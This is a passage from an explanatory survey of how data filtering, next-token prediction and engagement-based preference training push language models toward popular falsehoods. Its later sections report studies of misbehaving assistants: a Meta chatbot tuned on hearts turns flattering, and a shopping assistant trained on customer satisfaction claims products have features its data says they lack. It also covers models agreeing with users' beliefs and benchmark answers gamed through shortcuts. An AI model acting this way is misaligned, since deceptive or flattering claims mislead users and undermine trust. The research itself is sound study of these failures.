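ELI5 was still in use in 2025. *GneissWeb* (2025) reuses DCLM's classifier and adds a second, trained on synthetic text and on pages that a language model had rated as educational. *MiniCPM4* (2025) includes ELI5 among its positive examples, along with textbook-style material and other text that a language model had scored highly. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) compares the ELI5 recipe with one that takes its positive examples from the best-scoring part of its own collection.

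Other dataset builders have moved away from popularity. FineWeb-Edu uses a smaller classifier trained to imitate a language model's ratings of educational value. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes positive training examples drawn from exam questions, instructions, conversations with GPT-4 and material based on Wikipedia. New classifiers are now often compared with DCLM's. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a newer classifier makes training on general web text 1.35 times as efficient.

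A quality score can also determine how often a model trains on a page, much as copying does. The recipe in *Olmo 3* (2025) drops the lowest-scoring 40% of the pages on each topic and repeats the highest-scoring ones up to seven times. This repetition amplifies any bias in the classifier's scores.

None of this shows how the largest companies choose their text. Li and colleagues noted in 2024 that even companies that release their models' weights say little about the training text.

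### Whether quality filters favour reliable sources

Gururangan and colleagues tested this on a filter like GPT-3's. They rebuilt the classifier from its published description, using equal amounts of OpenWebText, Wikipedia and books as positive examples. They then used it to score about 9,900 articles from news outlets rated high for factual reporting and 7,700 from outlets rated low.

The two sets of scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.085). Given that p-value and samples of this size, any real difference is probably small. At any cut-off, the share of articles that pass differs by only about two percentage points between the two groups.

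The classifier's scores varied strongly with a text's topic, length and source. Among opinion pieces from American school newspapers, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than one about food. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, and using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5. Newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas also scored higher. Among essays for an English-language exam, the exam question predicted the score far better than the examiners' marks did.

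For news, then, reliability barely changes with this filter's score, so filtering leaves the balance between reliable and unreliable outlets roughly the same. The ratings describe whole outlets rather than single articles, and the test did not cover health sites or shops, which the classifier may well reject for not sounding like news. It also did not cover DCLM's classifier, which was trained on quite different positive examples.

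Writing style also affects the scores that language models give pages for educational value. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. Three educational classifiers, which score pages from 0 to 5, gave the originals an average of about 1.2 and the rewritten pages 1.5 to 1.6. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and just over 7% of the pages rose from a score of two or lower to the usual pass mark of three.

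This is causal Goodhart again, since the rewriting raised the measure without improving the page's educational content. The problem comes partly from the language model whose ratings were used to train the classifiers. Human raters scored 100 documents, most of them strongly affected by the rewriting, 0.77 points lower than the language model did.

### The "Brain Rot" experiment

In the studies above, popularity influenced the training text indirectly, through a classifier or a list of sites. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained models directly on popular posts. "Brain rot" is a popular term for what too much trivial online content supposedly does to people.

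The researchers started with about a million public posts on Twitter, now X. Their "junk" text consisted of posts shorter than 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total. The control text consisted of posts longer than 100 tokens with no such interactions. Each set came to about 1.2 million tokens. The team gave four existing models extra pretraining on one set or a mixture of both, then tuned them again on 5,000 instructions with responses. The models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Qwen3 4B, where "B" stands for billions of weights.

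The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, including those for two more control texts. ARC-Challenge is a set of hard school science questions, which the model answered after being told to reason step by step. RULER tests whether a model can find and combine information in a long text. The AdvBench score measures how far a model complies with harmful requests, so lower is better.

| Text for the extra pretraining | ARC-Challenge | RULER | AdvBench risk |
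|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long posts with no interactions | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Ordinary web pages (C4) | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

The junk posts did the most harm on every test, and the harm grew as their share of the mixture increased. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge was 71.2 when they made up 20% of the mixture, 69.3 at 50% and 64.1 at 80%.

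The result usually quoted is a 14.9-point drop, from 72.1 to 57.2. About a third of that gap comes from using long posts as the control, because they lowered the score less than random posts or even ordinary web pages did. Training on junk gave a score 9.6 points lower than training on random posts. These figures are for Llama 3 8B, the most sensitive of the four models. On the same test, the gap between control and junk was 4.5 points for Qwen2.5 7B, 6.7 for Qwen2.5 0.5B and 3.9 for Qwen3 4B.

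Junk posts differ from the control posts in both length and popularity, so Xing and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on posts selected by one trait at a time. When they selected by popularity alone, accuracy on ARC-Challenge was 70.7 with unpopular posts and 54.1 with popular ones. When they selected by length alone, it was 75.2 with long posts and 65.2 with short ones. Popularity therefore mattered more for reasoning. Length mattered somewhat more on RULER and far more on AdvBench, where it changed the score by 28.6 points, compared with 6.4 for popularity.

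It isn't clear why training on popular posts does harm. The junk set was angrier and more negative than the control, but it contained fewer duplicates, so it wasn't more repetitive. Sorting the posts by content instead of popularity had a weaker effect. When GPT-4o-mini separated superficial or sensational posts from thoughtful ones, accuracy was 67.7 with the first group and 76.6 with the second, and mixing in 20% of the thoughtful posts removed the gap.

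Most of the extra errors came from leaving out the reasoning. In one breakdown, 75% of the junk-trained model's wrong answers on ARC-Challenge included no reasoning, compared with 30% for a model trained on posts chosen only for being short. Just 12% of the junk-trained model's wrong answers contained a factual error in the reasoning, though answers without reasoning could not be counted in this group.

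Further training did not fully repair the model, which suggests that it had picked up more than a habit of short replies. Xing and colleagues tuned it on 50,000 instructions, with 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk text, but the best of the repaired models still scored 17.3 points below the original on ARC-Challenge and 9 points below it on RULER. Extra pretraining on clean web text helped less than the instructions did. Detailed criticism from a stronger model got the junk-trained model to write out its reasoning again, but having it criticize its own answers did not help.

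However, the size of the effect depends heavily on the training settings. At a tenth of the learning rate, the gap on RULER between models trained on control text and those trained on junk text shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3.

These results may not apply to commercial chatbots. All four models are small by current standards, although Llama 3 70B also lost 5 points on ARC-Challenge after training on the junk posts. The posts came from a single platform and made up all of the extra training text, whereas in ordinary pretraining a million tokens of tweets would be a tiny fraction of the trillions used. The tests covered reasoning, long texts, safety and something like personality, but not whether the models had become more likely to repeat popular falsehoods.

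The tweet result can still be compared with DCLM's, because ARC-Challenge is one of the 22 tests in CORE. Learning from upvoted explanations helped DCLM's filter raise the CORE average, while training on popular tweets lowered the ARC-Challenge score. The kind of content people voted on seems to matter more than the fact that they voted. ELI5 readers reward answers that explain something, but a short post can collect 500 likes for a joke or an insult.

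DCLM's better scores, however, are not evidence of fewer popular errors. One of the 53 tests in its full set covers common misconceptions, with 219 questions, and a rise in the overall average is weak evidence of improvement on that test. The rule for choosing ELI5 answers uses karma and the number of comments, so a clear, friendly answer that repeats a myth can become a positive example as easily as one that corrects it.

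## How predicting text teaches common falsehoods

No filter removes every page that repeats a myth. What a model learns from the remaining pages depends on how pretraining scores its predictions. The score for each token, called the *loss*, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next in the text. The loss is close to zero when that probability is near 1 and large when it is near 0. Training changes the weights to lower the average loss.

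Suppose that a question has one true and one false answer, and that 70% of the texts that answer it give the false one. If a model gives the false answer a probability of q, its average loss over these texts is

L(q) = −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

The loss is lowest where its slope, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), equals zero, which happens only at q = 0.7.

| Probability of the false answer | Average loss |
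|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.23 |
| 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 |

A model that gave the true answer a probability of 0.99 would have about five times the loss of one that matched the proportions in the texts, so further training would push it towards the false answer. More text of the same kind wouldn't help, because the best prediction would still give the false answer a probability of 0.7.

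To produce an answer, software often picks words at random according to these probabilities, after adjusting them with a setting called the *temperature*, T. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 the false answer comes out 70% of the time, and at T = 0.5 about 84% of the time. As T approaches zero, the most likely answer's share approaches 100%. Someone who saw only the answers at that setting could not tell whether 70% of writers make the false claim or all of them do.

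The software may not repeat the most common claim, because it picks one token at a time and texts that agree may use different words. Suppose 70% of the texts are false and open in three different ways, which make up 25%, 25% and 20% of all the texts, while the true ones all open with "No". Then "No" is the most likely opening, at 30%, even though most of the texts are false.

### How context changes the answer

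The figure of 70% is an average over different kinds of text. Suppose 750 forum posts and 250 textbook passages answer the question. The false answer appears in 90% of the posts (675) and 10% of the passages (25), or 700 of the 1,000 texts. The prediction with the lowest loss gives the false answer a probability of 0.9 after an input that looks like a forum thread and 0.1 after one that looks like a textbook, and a model can make both predictions with the same weights.

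Most inputs are less clear-cut. Suppose an input contains a technical term that is k times as common in the textbook passages as in the posts. Since posts outnumber passages by three to one, the probability of the false answer is

(2.7 + 0.1k) / (3 + k)

This is 0.7 when k is 1 and 0.5 when k is 3. A model that always gives its most likely answer would switch from the false answer to the true one as k passed 3. In principle, asking about "osteoarthritis" could produce the opposite answer to asking about "achy joints".

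### Rare claims, disputed claims and reliable sources

The calculation so far assumes that the model has learned the frequencies well. Common sentences contribute most to the total loss, so a model with limited capacity reduces its loss most by learning those. This fits the earlier finding that models recall frequent facts more reliably. If only ten texts discuss an obscure remedy, and seven of them say it works, they are too few for the model to learn the figure of 0.7. It will probably rely on what people write about remedies in general, which is mostly that they work.

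In real training text, the effect of rarity is hard to separate from the effect of disagreement. In the Dolma collection, the magnet claim is rare and mostly endorsed, while the claim about vaccines and autism is common and mostly rebutted. Jia and colleagues compared twelve claims. A stronger test would plant invented claims in the training text and separately vary how many documents mention each claim and what share of them endorse it.

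Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the text in each kind of source, whether or not that text is right, so it doesn't directly teach the model to trust reliable sources. A model can learn that medical reviews contradict the magnet claim and that shops endorse it, yet not learn to favor the reviews.

Models may even have difficulty telling sources apart. According to *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark for media literacy in models, pretraining text usually isn't labeled with its origin, so models have to distinguish sources mainly by superficial features of style. They also seldom see two documents on the same subject side by side during training. Some researchers have added each document's web domain to the training text, which would give models a better cue, but *The SMeL Test* describes the resulting models as small proofs of concept. Research reviewed in *Whom to Trust About the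 Unseen* (2026) found that models systematically prefer some sources over others when the input names them.

### TruthfulQA in 2021

If common falsehoods come from good prediction, a model that predicts better might tell more of them. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) ran the best-known test of this idea, *TruthfulQA*. They wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, and tried them on the largest version of GPT-3 (175 billion weights). They dropped the questions it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used that experience to write another 380 that they expected to mislead some people and models, and included these without testing them on GPT-3. The 817 questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories.

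An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false about the real world. Because "No comment" met this standard, the researchers also judged whether each answer was informative. For a human baseline, one person answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested limit of two minutes per question.

| Answers | GPT-3 with its best prompt | Human participant |
|---|---|---|
| True | 58% | 94% |
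| True and informative | 21% | 87% |
| False and informative | 42% | 6% |

More than half of the test questions were left after a filter removed ones that were easy for GPT-3, so the 58% does not estimate how often it was right about ordinary questions. More surprisingly, the largest models in most families were the least truthful. The biggest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. When Lin and colleagues asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model's output was truthful but useless: "You smash a mirror." A larger model's answer was that the mirror shatters into a million pieces, and the largest model's was that you get seven years of bad luck.

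Lin and colleagues explained this by distinguishing two causes of error. GPT-3 gave the product of 1241 and 123 as 14,812 instead of 152,643 because it had not learned multiplication well enough from its training text. A larger model should make fewer mistakes of this kind. The answer that breaking a mirror brings bad luck has a different cause, which is that people write this about mirrors. A larger model fits the training text more closely, so it should give more such answers.

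They also considered a rival explanation, that their questions exploited quirks of large models unrelated to imitation. This was a serious possibility because they had filtered the questions against the largest GPT-3 model, not the smaller ones. But scores also fell similarly as models got larger in the GPT-Neo/J family, which wasn't used in the filtering. Rewording the questions changed the scores little.

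In the most convincing check, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into an ordinary trivia or common-sense question with the same form. Larger models did better on these control questions in every model family.

Evasive answers like the one about the mirror may explain some of the small models' lead, but they cannot explain all of it, because the larger models also did worse when they had to choose among prewritten answers. No model did significantly better than random guessing on that version of the test.

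Lin and colleagues doubted that making GPT-3 five times larger would improve its score much. They expected larger gains from combining size with better prompts or with training the model to do something other than imitate web text.

### Newer models

The decline with size has not continued. In January 2025, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* reported that the highest scores now often came from the most capable models. The strongest model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance on a new two-choice version. The test therefore has little room to distinguish the much stronger models released since.

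Later training explains part of the improvement, but the creators noted that scores now seemed to rise with model size even among base models, which have only been pretrained. They were less sure whether this held for free-form answers.

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) examined 63 base models from 16 families. In most families, multiple-choice scores on TruthfulQA fell as models grew, then rose again beyond a certain size. This turning point ranged from about 0.12 billion weights in the OPT family to 7 billion in Falcon. Some of these estimates are rough. The Pythia estimate is 3.5 billion, but its range of uncertainty extends to 13.4 billion, larger than any Pythia model. Scores did not fall at any size tested in Phi and Qwen3, two families trained on more carefully selected text, although other changes in training may have contributed.

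A fall followed by a rise is roughly what one would expect if models learn a myth before they learn who repeats it. The link between broken mirrors and bad luck is easy to learn. It takes more capacity to learn that a superstition fits a folk tale but usually doesn't answer a plain factual question. This is a conjecture, and another possible explanation is that the test was in recent models' training data.

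Very small models still do badly. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy rose with size in every model family, but Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion weights, answered only 22.4% of TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with about 26% expected from random guessing. The models typically stated 80% to 100% confidence regardless of size, so a user could not have identified the weak ones from their stated confidence.

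### Leaked questions and guessable answers

TruthfulQA's questions and answers have been public since 2021, and some have ended up in text that developers use for training. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the training of a family of open models, checked public datasets for overlap with common tests. It found that 19.1% of TruthfulQA's items overlapped with ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT, and 9.2% with another large set of chats. The Tülu team left both collections out of its training data, but other developers may have trained on them.

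An overlapping question does not prove that a model has memorised the answer. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) tested for memorisation more directly, by having models fill in an answer option missing from their input. Google's Gemma 7B reproduced enough of the missing text on TruthfulQA to count as contaminated, while Llama 3.2 1B reproduced almost none.

Large parts of a test can leak into a base model's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) let four base models keep writing after they had answered a test question, to see whether they would recite others from the same test. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 85% of OpenBookQA, a science test, with the correct answers, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base wrote out none of it. With no credit given for recited questions, ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first place to last. TruthfulQA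 was not among the 20, so these figures don't measure how much leaks have raised scores on it.

Test-takers can also guess many of the answers without knowing the facts. The original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA had one correct answer and four or five wrong ones, several of which were often paraphrases of each other. Since only one option could be correct, a test-taker could rule out the paraphrases and choose the odd one out. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) calculated that simple rules like this could in theory score 79.6% without looking at the question.

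TruthfulQA's creators responded with the two-choice version. Nearly all models scored higher on it than on the original, and the creators took this as a sign that the models had not been exploiting the extra options much. The comparison is weak evidence because a random guess is right half the time with two options but at most a fifth of the time with five or six.

The new version also has shortcuts. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) built a simple classifier that uses six features of an answer, including its length, hedging words and negations, but not the question. It told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time. Negation was the most useful feature. According to the project's website, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This is hard to avoid in a test about myths, where the right answer is so often "no".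 Namjoo and colleagues also mention a small language model that reached 83% after training on the answer options alone.

Removing the pairs that most revealed the correct answer left 476 of 790 and lowered the classifier's accuracy to 52.2%. Fourteen open models ranked in much the same order on the shorter test as on the full one, which suggests that the shortcuts did not badly distort comparisons between those models.

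A high score on the multiple-choice versions is therefore weak evidence that a model avoids popular falsehoods. The main 2021 result is more reliable, because people judged the models' free-form answers and because the models of that time could not beat chance on the multiple-choice questions even with the shortcuts available.

### What survives a summary

Training text might also influence which parts of a story a model repeats. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, tested this with a version of the telephone game. They asked ChatGPT to shorten a story, then to shorten its own summary, and so on for three steps. They ran each chain five times, using material from five earlier experiments in which people had passed stories along.

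People in such experiments tend to keep negative, threatening and social details and lose the rest. ChatGPT did much the same. In a report on an imaginary running shoe, it tended to keep the warning that a strap could cause sprained ankles and drop the remark about how the maker analyses your running. On average, it kept threat-related statements at a rate 52 percentage points higher than other statements. The gap was 32 points for social information over other details, 12 points for negative events over positive ones, and only 6 points for details that fitted gender stereotypes. Most of the loss came in the first summary, so one request is enough to produce the effect.

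A summary can introduce falsehoods as well as leave out dull details. In one story, a man takes an old woman's bag, which could be help or theft. ChatGPT mostly interpreted such ambiguous details negatively, so its summary could report a theft that the original never mentioned.

Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute these preferences to the training text, where attention-grabbing stories are common because people have long retold them. That is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the training text, and ChatGPT had also been through later tuning. The shoe result also has a simpler explanation. The prompt asked for help for a friend who wanted to buy the product, and a sensible adviser would mention the sprained ankles first. The researchers tested the version of ChatGPT available in January 2023 and used a single wording for the request, so the effects may be quite different in size today.

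### Whether models hold the truth but fail to say it

A model could repeat common falsehoods and still represent which claims are true. Textbooks on thousands of subjects are mostly right, so a general representation of truth would help a model predict all of them. On this view, the 70% describes only what the model says by default, and the right context or further training could lead it to give true answers instead.

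*Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) provides some evidence for this view. It tested a method that chooses between candidate answers using the activity of selected components inside a model. In a comparison of larger models, this method picked out true answers more accurately than choosing the answer the model gave the highest probability, for every model and dataset. Its accuracy was 78% with Gemma 2 9B and 70% with the smaller Gemma 2 2B, so the internal signal seems to get stronger with model size.

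Training after pretraining also appears to draw on what a model has already learned. TruthfulQA's creators found that base models scored well below chat models that did about as well on tests of general ability. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how many examples it took to bring a model's untruthfulness down to a set level. The number fell roughly in inverse proportion to the model's size, so a model twice as large needed about half as many. So large a drop would be unexpected if training had to teach every fact from scratch. However, larger models had a much smaller advantage when the target was set relative to each model's starting error, which suggests that they benefited partly from starting closer to the goal.

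The results from 2021 are less favourable to the idea. The choice of prompt significantly affected how often GPT-3's answers were true, but not how often they were both true and informative. Telling it to be truthful mostly made it assert fewer falsehoods, but didn't make it give more correct information. If GPT-3 had held the right answers, these prompts might have drawn out more of them, although a better prompt or some training might still have done so.

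A model's internal representations can mislead researchers as well. Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers on the representations that nine models produced for TruthfulQA's true and false answers. They then tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the negations, hedging and length typical of true ones. Five of the nine classifiers did worse than chance. The one based on Llama 3.2 3B chose the true answer only 27% of the time, compared with 63% on naturally written pairs. It had partly learned how true answers are usually worded. Training it on the cleaned set of 476 pairs raised its accuracy on the 131 pairs to 45%, which is still no better than guessing.

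Researchers can also test an internal signal by changing it. Amin added a supposed "truth direction" to the internal activity of a Pythia model with 410 million weights, and this altered its output on 60% of the prompts. One of the published examples starts from the premises that all birds can fly and that penguins are birds. The unaltered model continued with text about a trade agreement with Canada, while the altered model wrote that the Antarctic is a paradise for penguins. The second continuation is more relevant, but it is not evidence that the change made the model more truthful.

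Whether a model has learned the truth probably depends on the question. When the training text contains few rebuttals of a myth, such as the claim that magnets relieve arthritis, the model may have learned little besides the myth, and no prompt can bring out information it never learned.

A model may also have learned the truth and still give answers that conflict with it. *MedRedFlag* (2026) tested models on real health questions that rest on a false assumption. OpenAI's GPT-5, since superseded, addressed the false assumption in 88% of cases but accommodated it in 73%, which means many of its replies must have corrected the assumption and still given advice as if it were true. How a model uses what it has learned depends heavily on its later training, and training on what people prefer can weaken the link between what it represents as true and what it says.

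## Training on upvotes, ratings and time spent

Chatbot users may react to a reply by pressing a heart or a thumbs-down, continuing the conversation, or never coming back. A company can log each reply with the reaction that followed, fit a reward model to these reactions, and tune the chatbot to score well on that model. It then releases the new version and logs people's reactions to it for the next round of training. The company can add accuracy checks at any point, but this loop doesn't require them.

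### From Reddit votes to a reward model

Chatbots in 2020 often gave replies that were relevant but dull. In *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to predict which replies people would find engaging, using the votes and responses on Reddit comments. Given a conversation and a possible reply, their system, DialogRPT, predicts how many direct responses the reply would get, how long the exchange would continue after it, and its upvotes minus its downvotes.

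Raw counts would have been misleading because early comments collect more votes than late ones, and a dull comment in a busy forum can get more votes than a good one in a quiet forum. The researchers therefore compared only replies to the same comment, written within an hour of each other, where one had clearly more feedback. They trained on 133 million pairs, using about a third of them for a separate scorer that rates how human a reply sounds.

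For each pair, the model gives a score h₊ to the reply with more feedback and a score h₋ to the other. The loss is

L = −log σ(h₊ − h₋), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns the gap between the scores into a probability that the first reply wins. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. A gap of 2 in the right direction gives a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13, while the same gap in the wrong direction gives a loss of 2.13. Developers commonly use this loss to fit reward models to people's preferences. It is called the *Bradley–Terry* loss, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published a method for ranking things by paired comparisons in 1952.

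Suppose that 80% of people prefer a hopeful reply about magnets and arthritis to an accurate one. The loss is lowest when σ(h₊ − h₋) is 0.8, so the hopeful reply scores log 4, or about 1.39 points, higher than the accurate one. The reward model then predicts people's choices as well as possible, and more comparisons of this kind would not change its ranking.

Tuning can exaggerate the preference for the hopeful reply, which one person in five rejects. The exaggeration grows as the penalty λ for drifting from the original chatbot gets weaker. If the original chatbot gave the two replies equally often, then by the e^(r/λ) rule described earlier, the tuned one gives the hopeful reply 80% of the time when λ is 1, 94% when λ is 0.5 and 99.6% when λ is 0.25.

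The DialogRPT model correctly picked the reply with more direct responses in 75% of test pairs, the one that led to the longer exchange in 70%, and the one with more votes in 68%. A baseline that always preferred replies of a typically successful length scored 60%, 54% and 53%. Questions tended to keep a conversation going. After the comment "I love NLP!" (natural-language processing), the model predicted a long exchange for "Can you tell me how it works?" and a very short one for "Me too!". It predicted the most upvotes for a reply offering a free textbook.

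These engagement measures differ from one another and from what people say they like. On Reddit, the correlation between a comment's votes and its number of direct responses was only 0.35. Gao and colleagues asked people to choose between machine-written replies. The formula that best fit the participants' choices gave predicted upvotes a positive weight and predicted direct responses a negative one. The three feedback scores together matched those choices 63% of the time, and adding the score for sounding human raised this to 79%.

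DialogRPT only ranked existing replies, but its creators suggested using its score as a reinforcement learning reward. *Proto* (2021) describes a later dialogue system that used only DialogRPT's human-likeness scorer. Its developers noticed that DialogRPT ranked more informative replies higher when the conversation called for facts. They based this on a few examples, and an informative reply can still be false, but it suggests that scores learned from online conversation need not favour empty chatter.

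### A reward for hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used feedback from real users to train its chatbot, Meta AI. The team trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can add to a message. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the team raised the share of such messages to 10% in a training set of a million.

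The reward model predicted changes in hearts well. For ten versions of the chatbot, its average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts after release. The team then used it to train a chatbot with 70 billion parameters. Three versions had the same rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), but gave predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

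Meta compared the versions in an *A/B test*, which randomly assigns users to different versions of a product. The version with a weight of 0.1 got 9.7% more hearts than the version with none, and the version with a weight of 0.3 got 28% more. If the starting rate was close to one heart per 1,000 messages, a 28% rise means about three extra hearts per 10,000 messages.

The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. Users often give hearts at the end of a friendly conversation, and too much optimisation led the chatbot to repeat farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model also tended to give refusals lower scores, including proper ones, because users seldom give them hearts. Helpfulness and safety scores both fell, although Han and colleagues write in their introduction that training maintained both. Helpfulness fell further when hearts had more weight.

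They recommend using predicted hearts only alongside other checks, including one for factuality, because the score mainly reflects positive tone. The advice is sensible, but a factuality check is much harder to build than a count of hearts.

### CharacterFlywheel

Another Meta project repeated the loop for more than a year. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, where people create AI characters and talk to them. The team's stated goal was to increase engagement. They developed seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and released eight more by April 2025.

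The main reward was based on the choices of trained annotators, not on clicks. The annotators compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one, and the team fitted Bradley–Terry reward models to these choices. The team also trained smaller models to predict what users would do, such as writing again within ten minutes or pressing thumbs-up, but in the end used these predictions only to help select training examples.

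One reason for this caution is that users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but did give one to the final answer, so the reward model favoured wordy answers over asking what the user meant. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when saying thanks or good night, which rewarded flattery. Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, had a very different balance of positive and negative reactions from others, so a reward model could predict reactions partly from the kind of conversation rather than the quality of the reply.

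A reward model also goes out of date as the chatbot and its users change. One trained on comparisons up to September 2024 picked the reply annotators preferred in 61% of live test conversations from the same period, but in only 50–51% of those from the next three batches, which is no better than guessing. A model trained on all the data up to late December reached 67% on the newest batch. Each round of training therefore needs fresh comparisons.

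Nie and colleagues compared each public version with the old one in a seven-day A/B test, usually giving each 10% of traffic. *Engagement breadth* is the average share of the test's periods in which a user engaged at all. *Engagement depth* is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at least once. Seven of the eight versions raised both. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

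Version 12 was the exception. Before release, the team measured its win rate, the share of prompts for which a reward model scored its reply higher than the old version's. The win rate was 70.7% with the reward model trained on user traffic, well above the 50–65% typical of successful versions, but 43.7% with the one trained on internal testers' conversations. In the A/B test, breadth rose by 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%.

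Depth probably didn't fall because the new version attracted more people who stay briefly, since breadth barely moved. The researchers blame over-optimisation of the reward model, which fits the rise-and-fall curves described earlier. They also noticed a sharp rise in emojis, but emojis alone can't explain the failure, because version 11 also used many and increased depth by 18.2%.

After this failure, the team capped win rates at 65%, with 60% as the ideal. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within the cap, and engagement rose again. Version 14 gained 8.8% in breadth and 11.2% in depth. The cap may not explain the whole increase, since the team also changed its annotator instructions and training data. One failure is weak evidence for an exact limit, but such a strong disagreement between two reward models is a useful warning.

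The fix restored engagement, which is itself a proxy, and the A/B tests did not measure whether the characters' claims were true. The team tracked many other qualities of the replies, including length, emojis, needless refusals and a preachy tone. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%. The team also ran standard tests to check that the model could still handle factual questions. Version 7 scored below the Llama model it came from on all eight tests in the published comparison, falling from 83.6% to 79.5% on the MMLU exam questions and from 68.0% to 50.5% on a hard mathematics test.

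Version 7 came before the public launch, so users' clicks probably didn't cause those drops. Neither test measures whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. Truth may also matter less in this product than in an assistant, since a role-play character can say something false without misleading anyone.

### Claims that stop following the facts

Shopping makes it easier to measure how preference training affects truthfulness, because a product either has a feature or doesn't. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to truth. The study used small Llama models as shopping assistants. The assistant had information about each product's features, while the customer could see only the prices.

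In each of the 3,600 scenarios, the customer wanted a particular feature. The assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature in a third of the scenarios and lacked it in another third. In the rest, the entry was missing. The table shows Llama 3 8B's claims about the feature before and after training on preferences that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

| Assistant's information about the feature | Claimed the product had it, before | Claimed the product had it, after | Claim matched the information, before | Claim matched the information, after |
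|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Missing from the data | 20.9% | 84.5% | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 61.9% | 25.8% |

Averaged over the three conditions, the assistant's claims matched the information 71% of the time before training and 44% afterwards. The trained assistant was more accurate when the news was good, but only because it gave good news almost regardless of the information.

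To measure how closely the claims followed the information, Liang and colleagues used a statistic called Cramér's V. For a table with three kinds of information and three kinds of claim, it is

V = √(χ² / 2n)

where n is the number of cases and χ² measures how far the counts depart from what one would expect if claims and information were unrelated. V is 0 when there is no association and 1 when the association is perfect. It fell from 0.575 to 0.269.

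To test whether the model could no longer identify the facts or had stopped reporting them, the researchers also put the questions in multiple-choice form and treated the probability the model gave to an answer as its belief. The beliefs changed much less than the claims did. The researchers' "Bullshit Index", which is 1 minus the absolute correlation between beliefs and claims, rose by 0.285 on a scale from 0 to 1. Preference training had mainly weakened the connection between the model's multiple-choice answers and its statements to the customer.

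Evaluators gave more than 80% of the trained assistant's replies the top rating. But *paltering*, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true, became more common, and the loss associated with it grew from 0.49 to 0.89 in a statistical model of how well customers' choices turned out.

This experiment is close to a worst case, because the models were small even by 2025 standards and the customers could not check what they were told. In a broader test with 100 kinds of assistant, the same training increased each of four kinds of misleading language by only about 8–10%. Those results are also less certain, because human judges hardly agreed on which replies contained such language, while there is much less room to disagree about whether a product has a feature.

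### Do people prefer false answers?

Preference training can teach a chatbot to make false claims if the people who compare replies sometimes prefer those claims. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for such preferences in 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had used to train its early assistants. They had GPT-4 describe how the two replies in each pair differed on 23 features, then fitted a model that used those differences to predict which reply people preferred.

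Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which reply won a comparison, but truthfulness also improved a reply's chances. No feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points. The results of training on these comparisons would depend on whether agreement or truthfulness mattered more when the two conflicted.

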